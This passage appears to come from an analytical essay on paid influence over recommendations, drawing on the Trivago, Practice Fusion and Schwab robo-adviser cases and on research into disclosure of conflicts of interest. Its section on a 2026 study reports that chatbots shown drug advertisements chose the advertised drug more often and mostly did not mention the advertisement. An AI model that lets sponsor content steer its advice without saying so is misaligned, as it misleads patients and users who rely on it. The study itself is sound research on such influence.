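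The same announcement gives an admitted overpayment of about A$38 million. The judgment gives both sides' agreed estimate as A$36,985,090, and neither document explains the difference of about A$1 million. The judge reduced the agreed estimate to about A$30 million by subtracting 18.94%, the share of booking value that Expedia's records showed as refunded after cancellations.

Both estimates are rough. Trivago had booking data from only some sites, where 2.96% of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held for all the clicks on more expensive top offers, users overpaid by a little over A$20 a booking. Trivago also couldn't tell which room type or extras each offer included, so some of the extra money may have bought a better room or breakfast.

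Trivago gained more in extra fees than users lost, because booking sites were bidding for the whole profit on a booking and the overcharge was only part of that profit. An operator can therefore have a strong incentive to steer people even when each of them loses little.

### What the court punished

Australian consumer law prohibits misleading conduct, and the court found that Trivago had misled people in several ways. Its television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price", which viewers would take to mean the cheapest. Its website presented the green offer as the cheapest or as otherwise better than the others. The website often showed a higher price in red above the green offer, for a time with a line through it, and this was sometimes the price of a different category of room. Trivago admitted that the advertisements were misleading and, in part, that the red prices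 were too.

The court left Trivago free to choose its top offers by fee, as long as it doesn't misdescribe them. The injunction in the Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment bars Trivago for five years from presenting a top offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it isn't. The ACCC's case concerned only the choice of offer for each hotel, not the order in which the site listed different hotels. The findings also depended on Trivago's advertising. The judge held that Trivago had led people to expect an impartial comparison until 2 July 2018, when the television campaign ended, and that the ACCC had not proved this for the later period.

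In April 2022 the judge set the penalty at A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. Trivago argued that it had profited by only about A$1.7 million from the extra fees, because it spent roughly three-quarters of its revenue on advertising. The judge replied that the advertising had brought more people to its website, so the extra revenue was itself a benefit, and that companies would see A$15 million as an acceptable cost of doing business. The penalty went to the government. There was no evidence that Trivago had compensated any user.

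The law here comes close to the idea of normative autonomy. Conduct that is "likely to mislead" breaks the law even if nobody can show that it misled a particular person, and a company can break the law by attracting people with a false belief even if they learn the truth before paying. But the statute protects people from false beliefs, so it doesn't cover a ranking that serves someone else if the company discloses this.

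### Trivago's defence

Trivago appealed, but three judges of the Federal Court of Australia upheld the trial decision in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). The judgment sets out Trivago's arguments at length.

Trivago said that ordinary users know how such websites work, including that they can sort and filter results, open further offers and hold the cursor over a button to read more. From December 2017 the "More Deals" button showed the lowest price among the offers behind it. Trivago argued that a user who saw a lower price there could hardly believe that the green one was the cheapest, and would take the green offer as a recommendation.

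The appeal judges answered that users see a ranked list as an objective response to their search, and that they decide quickly. Trivago had advertised itself as a way to avoid hours of searching. Between December 2016 and early January 2018, users clicked on a top offer in about 20 million sessions and opened the "More Deals" list in only 4.7 million. The trial judge had also accepted evidence from the behavioural economist Robert Slonim that many people faced with too many options take the first acceptable one. The lowest price on the button covered only sites that had met Trivago's minimum fee.

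Another argument was that the fee was a sign of an offer's quality. A booking site earns nothing from a click unless the user books, so it can afford to bid more for clicks on offers that people like. Parkes compared 85 pairs of offers from searches in July and August 2019 and found that the more expensive top offers had extras such as free cancellation more often. If so, ranking partly by fee would have served users, even though the software had no information about the extras.

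This could be true of some offers, and Bajanov accepted that the differences were statistically significant. But a site can also bid more because it charges more for the same room and so makes a larger margin on each booking, in which case a high fee is a sign of a bad deal. Nobody in court knew how the booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth or looked at the offers that Trivago had removed. Trivago called none of its staff to give evidence. The courts rejected the argument on this evidence, which seems right, though better data might have supported a weaker version.

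### Would an honest label have been enough?

Trivago partly disclosed the payments. From October 2017, users who hovered over an information button could read that the top offer reflected several factors, the last being the "level of compensation provided by the booking sites". In April 2019 Trivago added the words "How payments to us affect ranking" beside the button. The courts found the site misleading throughout. Many users would never open the text, and those who did would not learn who was paying whom, how much the payment counted, or that some cheaper offers were missing. The Federal Court of Australia found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Trivago "chose to use unclear language". Justice Moshinsky was more cautious in the penalty judgment, finding that Trivago had designed the website and the software intentionally but reaching no view on what its senior managers had known.

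The appeal judges doubted that anything less than a fuller account of the fee could have corrected the false impression, which suggests that a clear and prominent account might have done so. A label reading "This site pays us more per click. Cheapest offer: A$226" would remove the deception and most of the harm, because the user could click on the cheaper offer instead. A bare "Sponsored" beside the green figure would do much less. Users would learn that someone had paid, but not that the same hotel was available for less, and people in a hurry might click anyway. Experiments with AI chatbots have since tested whether such labels change what people choose, and the same doubt applies to Amazon's labelled advertisements in product search.

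Since May 2022, European Union Directive 2019/2161 has prohibited showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The directive added this practice to the EU's list of those that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the site promised the best price or that its layout gave a false impression. Even without its television campaign and green type, Trivago would break this rule if it didn't disclose the fees.

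In other ways the EU rule requires less than the Australian judges did. A site must disclose payment for ranking, but it doesn't have to point out the cheaper offer. It must separately explain the main ranking factors and their relative importance, but can do so in a section one click away from the results. Under the directive's preamble, general listing fees don't count as payment for ranking, so the rule might not cover a minimum fee for appearing at all. Trivago's April 2019 wording would probably have partly satisfied the rule, although the EU's general ban on misleading practices would still have applied to the rest of the page.

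The second of the five questions, whether the divergence from the user's interests was hidden, matters most in this case. Trivago's data showed that the divergence existed. The layout discouraged reflection, and an employee had written in an internal email that font sizes and colours significantly affect what users do, but showing a price in green would have harmed nobody if it had really been the lowest. Other comparison sites were a click away, but that helped only users who knew they had a reason to leave.

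The judge inferred that nearly everyone who clicked on a more expensive top offer would have chosen the cheapest one if they had understood the ranking. He had no survey but hardly needed one, because people use price comparison sites to pay less. The same inference would be much harder to draw about a list of different hotels, because a user might prefer a more expensive hotel for many reasons.

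## Practice Fusion: prescribing alerts paid for by an opioid maker

Unlike the people who overpaid for hotels through Trivago, patients may never see the software recommendations their doctors rely on, yet they bear the consequences. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied doctors with patient-record software. From 2016 to 2019, it displayed prompts about pain treatment that an opioid manufacturer had paid for and helped design. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true when it settled the criminal case.

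### What an alert does

A clinical decision support alert is a message that appears in a patient's electronic record while a doctor is using it. The software checks the record against a rule and, if the patient fits, suggests that the doctor consider certain information, carry out a test or fill in a form. Alerts help because no doctor can remember every guideline, and they appear while the doctor is deciding what to do. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, a senior official said that doctors count on such software for "unbiased medical information during critical encounters with patients".

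Practice Fusion generally gave its software away and earned part of its income by creating alerts for drug companies. Tens of thousands of healthcare providers used the software in millions of appointments a month.

### Selling the alert

The sponsor made extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive and release the drug slowly over many hours. Its leading product was officially labelled only for severe pain that needed long-term, round-the-clock treatment and that other drugs could not adequately control.

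Talks began in autumn 2013 and at first included a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but the companies dropped that idea. In April 2014 a Practice Fusion sales representative received an internal email warning that using sponsorship money to influence clinical decisions, unlike displaying a banner advertisement, had "legal implications". A year later the representative told colleagues that the average dose of the sponsor's leading drug was falling because doctors had become hesitant, "mostly" because of "political pressure". Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to counteract this. In its presentation, it proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the sponsor.

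Practice Fusion's staff calculated that the alerts would bring the sponsor 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, roughly six to eight times the cost. They knew that selling alerts on this basis was unlawful. The account's sales director wrote, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal", and added that they would walk the client through it instead.

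In September 2015, Practice Fusion asked for about $1 million at a meeting with marketing staff for the sponsor's three opioid brands. The proposal included a study of patient outcomes, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. An internal email the next day said the sponsor's product managers had no interest in the study and that "this was all about marketing". Under the final contract, effective from March 2016, the sponsor's marketing department paid $959,700. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of the sponsor's products.

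Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert. The sponsor's director of online marketing and Practice Fusion's sales director then proposed changes to make prescriptions more likely. The marketing director asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. The sales director, who was not a doctor, sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain, approved the draft.

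That same March, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they did start an opioid, to choose an immediate-release one at the lowest effective dose. People working on the alert at both companies read the guideline but left its recommendations out of the alert.

### What doctors saw

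The program went live in July 2016 as three linked alerts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or who had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third prompted doctors to create a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

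The payment determined whether the prompt existed, which patients triggered it and whether extended-release opioids were on the menu. A patient with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid could trigger a menu that listed the most dangerous kind on equal terms with physical therapy. The menu was in alphabetical order, with opioids sixth, and named no brand, so the payment did not buy a higher rank, and the formula that adds payment to an option's score doesn't describe this case.

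The alert departed from a federal quality measure that Practice Fusion could have cited in its defence. The measure called for a follow-up plan whenever an assessment found pain, but the alert prompted doctors for one only when the pain was chronic or had passed the threshold more than once. Practice Fusion could also have said that asking about pain is ordinary medicine. Doctors remained free to choose anything on the menu or nothing, but the alert omitted the warnings that would have helped them choose.

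The alerts' effect on prescribing is harder to determine. They appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019, and doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. But doctors who see many patients in pain would receive more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the sponsor that doctors were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, but it presented no comparison that could separate the effect of the alerts from other causes. Showing the alerts to a random half of doctors would have given a much better estimate of their effect.

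At the same meeting, Practice Fusion presented figures showing that pain had fallen for 39.17% of patients who received extended-release opioids, the smallest share for any treatment it compared. This doesn't prove that the drugs worked worst, since those patients may have been in a worse state to begin with, but it gave both companies a reason to re-examine what they were promoting. A lawyer for the sponsor considered pausing the program, but it continued. The materials that Practice Fusion supplied for a legal review did not explain the program's commercial purpose.

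### What Practice Fusion admitted

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) divides the sum as follows:

| Part | Amount | Standing of the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25,398,300 | Practice Fusion admitted the conduct |
| Forfeiture of the sponsor's payment | $959,700 | Practice Fusion admitted the conduct |
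| Civil settlements with the federal government and states | $118,642,000 | Allegations, apart from the conduct admitted in the criminal case |

The civil part also settled claims about thirteen other arrangements in which drug companies allegedly paid for alerts to increase their sales. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Practice Fusion let sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and in some cases draft its wording. The civil settlements also covered an unrelated claim that the company had obtained government certification for its software by misrepresenting what it could do. The $145 million therefore does not measure the harm from the opioid alerts.

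Practice Fusion admitted that it took the money to raise opioid sales, but not that sales rose as a result. Under the agreement, it would have to concede that the alerts caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions" only if it broke the terms and failed to fix the breach. Prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the two felony charges after three years if the company complied.

The sponsor appears in the court papers as "Pharma Co. X". The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later admitted paying Practice Fusion from April to December 2016 to recommend its opioids. According to VermontBiz's *Purdue Pharma pleads guilty to felonies related to marketing of prescription opioids*, Purdue's chairman told a federal court that one purpose of the prompt was to increase sales and that the company knew the payment was unlawful. No drug company had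 previously been guilty of a crime over its dealings with a records vendor, the department said.

### The doctor's judgement and the patient's consent

The alert interfered with the doctor's effort to work out what was best for a patient, not with a decision about the doctor's own money or health. A doctor who prescribed an opioid after seeing the alert might have endorsed every motive behind the decision, and so would pass Harry Frankfurt's test of autonomy. The alert is harder to defend if autonomy requires responsiveness to reasons, because the companies knew the CDC's reasons for caution and kept them out of the alert. It also fits Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence, because the companies judged the design by whether it raised prescriptions.

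Patients exercise their autonomy in medicine mainly through informed consent, which means agreeing to a treatment after learning about its risks and the alternatives. They depend on the doctor for nearly all of that information. If a paid prompt shaped which treatments the doctor considered, the patient could ask sensible questions, get sincere answers and still be choosing from options influenced by a marketing department. Even if the patient had asked whether the doctor took money from drug companies, the doctor could truthfully have said no.

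The alerts are hard to defend with the usual argument that users accept sponsorship in return for a free service. Doctors might have agreed to that exchange if someone had explained it, but the companies deliberately left brand names out of the messages. Patients had no part in the exchange and got no free software, yet their pain scores and diagnoses triggered the alerts. Patients could change doctors, but they had no reason to and no easy way to find out which records system the next one used.

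Bonicalzi and colleagues hold that a design meant to manipulate users wrongs them even when it fails. The same seems true of people who rely on the user when the design is meant to influence their treatment, as this one was. A patient whose doctor ignored the alert has a much smaller complaint than one who became addicted, but both can object that a company used their medical record to sell a drug to their doctor.

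### A ban on payment compared with a label

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully solicit or receive payment for recommending, or arranging for someone to order, anything that a federal health programme may pay for. The crime lay in taking the payment for that purpose, so US prosecutors did not have to show that any doctor held a false belief or that any prescription was wrong, whereas the Australian court had to work out what Trivago's users would have believed. It also means that labelling the alert "Sponsored by Purdue" would not have made the payment lawful.

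The ban makes sense when the user is choosing for someone else. Doctors would have learned from a label to be wary, but not what the guideline said, and patients would have received the warning only if doctors passed it on. The ban is also simpler for everyone who relies on the advice, because they don't have to estimate how much a payment has distorted it.

Banning such payments has drawbacks, though. A vaccine manufacturer had paid for an earlier Practice Fusion alert, and a reminder to vaccinate may be good for patients whoever pays for it. If sellers can't pay, someone else has to fund useful alerts. A ban also depends on enforcement. The U.S. Department of Justice complained that Practice Fusion had repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling, and had cooperated only after learning that charges were coming. The statute covers only goods and services that federal health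 programmes may pay for, so it doesn't protect someone booking a hotel. Even in medicine, US law allows drug companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public. Public Citizen's *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* asks the government to stop this.

The settlement still allowed sponsored alerts, but an independent organisation had to approve each one before it could appear. Practice Fusion removed all its paid alerts and paused new sales. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required the organisation to hire medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor and to ensure that alerts were "commercially neutral". A marketing department would have little reason to pay for an alert that met this standard. Practice Fusion also had to publish the documents behind the case on a public website,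 with the sponsor's name removed. This let outsiders see how the companies had built the alert, but too late to help doctors who had relied on it.

Practice Fusion proposed the candidates for overseer and paid the overseer's bills, but prosecutors made the final selection. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, prosecutors alleged that the company had given the overseer too little access to information and witnesses, left some expenses unpaid and failed to find a replacement when the overseer resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted an eleven-week extension. Its obligations ended on 13 April 2023 under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Practice Fusion, Inc* (2022).

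### A drug advertisement placed before an AI model

Patients and doctors now also ask AI chatbots medical questions. In *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (The Lancet Digital Health, November 2026), Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how advertising affects the answers. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the team gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the patient's details and the treatment options unchanged. In the main experiment, the models had to choose among four drugs, and the advertisement described its product without asking the model to recommend it.

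Across the study's 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. Jeannot (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* that the effect exceeded 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, with no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models tested. So a model doesn't have to be this easy to sway. The study tested versions from February 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

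The advertisements mostly shifted the choice among medically acceptable treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. Someone checking the answers against clinical guidelines would find nothing wrong with them. But acceptable treatments can still differ in price, side effects or convenience, in ways that may matter a great deal to a patient.

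In this experiment the model, like Practice Fusion's doctors, advised someone else after seeing a sponsor's message. The advertisement was labeled only in the text given to the model, so a person reading just the answer might not learn of the advertisement. When the researchers asked for free-text explanations, only 29.9% mentioned it. Jeannot adds that answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. A label therefore helps the patient only if it appears with the recommendation.

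The test was a simulation with one advertisement and one question per conversation. It did not cover specialised medical tools or measure what patients and doctors did with the answers. It also does not show that any chatbot company feeds drug advertisements to its model before a medical question. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review from October 2026, found two studies of commercial influence in consumer health chatbots, and neither showed systematic steering. Omar and colleagues recommend that developers and health systems keep promotional material separate from clinical advice, disclose any advertising that a model receives, and run the same cases with and without the advertising to see whether the recommendations change.

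## Schwab's automated investment adviser and the duty of loyalty

A ban on payment removes a conflict of interest before it can affect anyone's judgement. US law instead lets investment advisers keep some conflicts, but they owe each client a duty of loyalty, a legal duty to put the client's interests before their own. Some legal scholars want online platforms to owe their users a similar duty, so it matters how well the duty has worked when software gives the advice. One case that tested it concerns Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a service the US brokerage firm Charles Schwab launched in March 2015.

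The service is a robo-adviser, meaning software that chooses and manages investments. It recommends a mix of investments to suit the client's goals, how long they plan to invest and how much risk they can accept. It then buys and sells to keep the mix steady as markets move.

### How a free adviser made money

Most other robo-advisers charged an advisory fee, but Schwab charged none, according to LexBlog's account of the case. Instead, each portfolio held a preset share of cash, from about 6% to 30% depending on the client's risk profile. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

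Cash that earns little can cost a client as much as a fee. In an invented example, two clients each have $100,000 with different robo-advisers for a year in which investments return 5% and cash pays 2%. One adviser charges 0.3% and invests everything, while the other charges no fee but keeps 10% in cash.

| | Adviser with a fee | Adviser with cash |
|---|---|---|
| Return on investments at 5% | $5,000 | $4,500 |
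| Interest on cash at 2% | $0 | $200 |
| Advisory fee | −$300 | $0 |
| Client's gain | $4,700 | $4,700 |

The yearly cost of the cash as a share of the portfolio is c × (r − i), where c is the share held in cash, r is the return on the investments that the cash replaces, and i is the interest on the cash. Here the cost is 10% of 3%, or 0.3%. If the bank lends the $10,000 at 4.5%, it earns $450, pays the client $200 and keeps $250, while the client's stated fee is zero.

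Cash is also safer than most investments. If investments lost 5% that year, the client with cash would be down $4,300 and the other client $5,300. An adviser can therefore have honest reasons to recommend holding some cash. But holding more bonds can also lower risk, so a fair test compares the portfolio that holds cash with others that are equally risky.

### What the SEC found

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, made that comparison using Schwab's own data. *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that the data showed the cash would, under most market conditions, leave clients with less money at the same level of risk. But from March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients in its disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. It also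 advertised no advisory fees and no hidden fees, without mentioning what the cash would cost clients. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to LexBlog, the total was made up of almost $46 million in disgorgement (the return of wrongful gains), more than $5 million in interest and a $135 million penalty. The money was to go to clients, whereas Trivago's penalty went to the government and was smaller than the extra fees Trivago had collected. Schwab also had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures and marketing. Because Schwab settled, no court tested the SEC's evidence the way the Australian judges had tested the evidence against Trivago.

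The Schwab subsidiaries that gave the advice owed their clients a duty of loyalty. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is a fiduciary, someone the law requires to act for another person's benefit, even when software gives the advice. An adviser with a conflict of interest can satisfy the duty by eliminating the conflict or by disclosing it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The SEC charged Schwab with failing to disclose, not with holding too much cash. Clients had argued in a class action that putting so much of their money in cash was itself a breach of the duty. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads* (2022) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the suit six days before Schwab's settlement with the SEC.

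Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* reprints a statement in which Schwab defended the product. Schwab said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for letting it hold some of their money in cash, that it did not hide that it earned revenue this way, and that cash belonged in any sound investment strategy. Some clients might well accept that exchange if they understood it, particularly if they expected markets to fall. But they couldn't weigh it while they believed the cash was there to improve their returns.

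The settlement left the cash in the portfolios. *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* says that Schwab earns income from the cash and that holding it lowers performance "under certain market conditions". The SEC had found that the cash lowered performance under most conditions. A client who read the new wording would learn of the conflict but could easily underestimate how often it would cost them money.

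### How disclosure can make advice worse

If advisers can satisfy the duty of loyalty by disclosing a conflict, the duty protects clients only as well as disclosure does. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how well disclosure protects people, using jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

The researchers randomly assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each one for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, and they wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. One group of advisers earned money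 on the same terms, while the others earned more the further the estimator overshot the true value, up to $5.50. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator also saw a note in large bold type disclosing how the adviser was paid.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
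| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about their conflict. Their suggestions were $7.10 above their private estimates, compared with $3.32 when the conflict was hidden. Estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between the suggestion and their answer grew by only about $2.50, which wasn't enough to offset the $4 rise in the suggestions. The increase in estimators' errors was statistically significant, while the fall in their pay narrowly missed the usual threshold.

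The jars were an awkward test because the students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes made their estimates more accurate. With disclosure, the average estimate was $18.14, almost the same as the average true value of $18.16, although individual estimates were further off.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment, which avoided this problem by using house prices. Its 261 participants estimated what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. Advisers could see recent sale prices and tax valuations of similar homes nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds and, from the third round, learned the actual price of the previous house. Cain's dissertation reports that advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, whether or not the estimator knew how they were paid. Advisers with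 a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 when it was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, which tended to improve their answers. But *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less with disclosure than without it.

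The researchers propose two explanations. Advisers who expect a warning to make clients sceptical may exaggerate to compensate, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing. Follow-up studies supported moral licensing more strongly, since participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone after a disclosure. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down for fear that obvious exaggeration would put people off.

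Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes. The better roll had more than twice the expected value of the other, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took the worse roll. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, compared with 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but rejecting it then implied that the adviser was corrupt. They followed the bad advice less often if they could decide in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict secretly from someone else.

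### Later experiments on disclosure

Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest. The new results showed little or no sign that disclosure made the people they advised less accurate, but combining them with the original results showed that disclosure left those people with less money. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence about how clients react.

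In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated only the estimators' half of the coin experiment, showing people photographs of jars online with simulated advice set at the averages from the original study. People who received the disclosed, more inflated advice made errors 34% larger than people who received the undisclosed advice. This confirms that people discount biased advice too little, but because Robertson fixed the advice in advance, it isn't a second test of whether disclosure makes advisers give worse advice. People with no adviser missed the true value by $11.65 on average, so ignoring a biased expert wasn't a good option either. An unbiased second adviser helped more than any other remedy Robertson tested.

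Some experiments contradict the original finding. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* found that disclosure made no difference overall, and that advisers didn't think deception was any more acceptable after it. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made professional financial and medical advisers less biased, apparently by reminding them to put clients first. When ordinary participants played the adviser, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice.

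Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favourable experiments often made it obvious when an adviser was lying. The right advice is usually less clear in practice, so advisers can sincerely believe in advice that also pays them. This seems to apply to Schwab's claim that cash belongs in any sound strategy. That is a respectable opinion, and a client would struggle to tell whether a particular amount of cash was chosen because of it or to increase the bank's profits.

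Vague warnings seem to do little. In another study in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Others read only that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. This wording imitated financial firms' boilerplate, and Cain quotes a Schwab disclosure as an example. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

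Only some of this applies to software. A robo-adviser has no conscience that disclosure could ease, and few clients would worry about offending it. But people at the company decide how much cash it holds, and they might feel freer to raise the amount once the small print mentions it. Software that learns from its own revenue could also learn to push clients harder to offset a warning, without anyone intending it, though none of these experiments tested that. *Nothing to Declare* reports experiments in which disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. A robo-adviser can avoid it by charging a fee, as most of Schwab's competitors did.

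In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers who use predictive data analytics, including artificial intelligence, in their dealings with investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the rule's aim as stopping firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investor's expense. Firms would have had to eliminate these conflicts of interest or neutralise their effects, and disclosure alone would not have been enough. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected that the rule would be burdensome and could discourage innovation. The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that it will not issue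 a final version and would need to make a new proposal to pursue such a rule. Advisers still owe their existing duty of loyalty, which allows them to keep a conflict if they disclose it.

### Extending the duty to online platforms

Hotel sites and social networks do not ordinarily owe their users a duty of loyalty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since 2014 that many online companies should owe one. His *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) develops the idea of an "information fiduciary". In the definition that Haupt (2020) quotes in *Platforms as Trustees*, this is a person or business with special duties about the information it obtains through its relationship with someone.

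The argument rests on an analogy with doctors, lawyers and accountants. These professionals learn a lot about their clients, who have little ability to check their work, so the law requires them to be careful, discreet and loyal. In a later restatement, whose abstract appears in Barnold Law's *Fiduciaries* (2020), Balkin argues that people depend on digital companies in a similar way. The companies collect data about people, use it to predict and control what they do, and sell third parties access to them. The definition doesn't depend on the kind of software, so it could also cover an AI chatbot that someone has told about their debts or health.

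Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog reach a similar conclusion from privacy law. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), they propose barring companies from designing products or using people's data in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them. Because this rule covers design as well as data, it would apply to a misleading "top pick" label even if the operator had collected no personal information.

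These are mostly proposals for new legislation. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* notes that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and argues that the idea is more useful as a model for a statute. In December 2018 a group of Democratic senators introduced a bill based on it. Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies* adds that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared to endorse the idea in an interview a few months later. This is some reason to suspect that Facebook did not expect the idea to change much.

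Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that the law should act against the platforms but doubt that it should do so by treating them as information fiduciaries. A doctor may be tempted to order unnecessary tests, but medicine could survive without them. For a platform funded by advertising, the conflict may be part of its normal business. Khan and Pozen argue that the fiduciary model could solve only a small fraction of the problems with platforms, and only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, weakening the basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. A strict duty might make the advertising business illegal, while a duty loose enough to permit it would do little for users. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, likewise finds supporters of the idea vague about how a company would reconcile its duties to users and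 shareholders.

Andrew Tuch answers Khan and Pozen in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). The corporate-law argument is the weaker part of Khan and Pozen's objection, because directors have to pursue a company's interests within the law. A statute requiring loyalty to users would limit what directors could do for shareholders, just as safety laws do. Schwab has shareholders, and its subsidiaries owe clients a duty of loyalty.

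Without such a statute, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024, Midpage), a shareholder of Meta, which owns Facebook, complained that its directors had maximised the company's own value while harming the wider economy, and therefore his other investments. The harms he listed included misinformation and damage to young people's mental health. According to the opinion published by the Delaware Courts, the focus of directors' duties on their own firm may be so fundamental that people hardly notice it. Corporate law is therefore unlikely to develop a duty to users by itself.

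Khan and Pozen's argument about incentives is harder to answer, and the Schwab case supports it. Schwab owed its clients a duty of loyalty, a specialist regulator oversaw it, and anyone could measure its product's results in dollars. Yet according to the SEC, the company based the amount of cash clients held on its own profit for more than three years. Users of a social network would be protected by a newer duty and would have no such measure. But Schwab's duty did give the SEC a basis for recovering about four times the disgorgement for clients. A company has a reason to behave better if it expects the regulator to notice misconduct and impose such a penalty.

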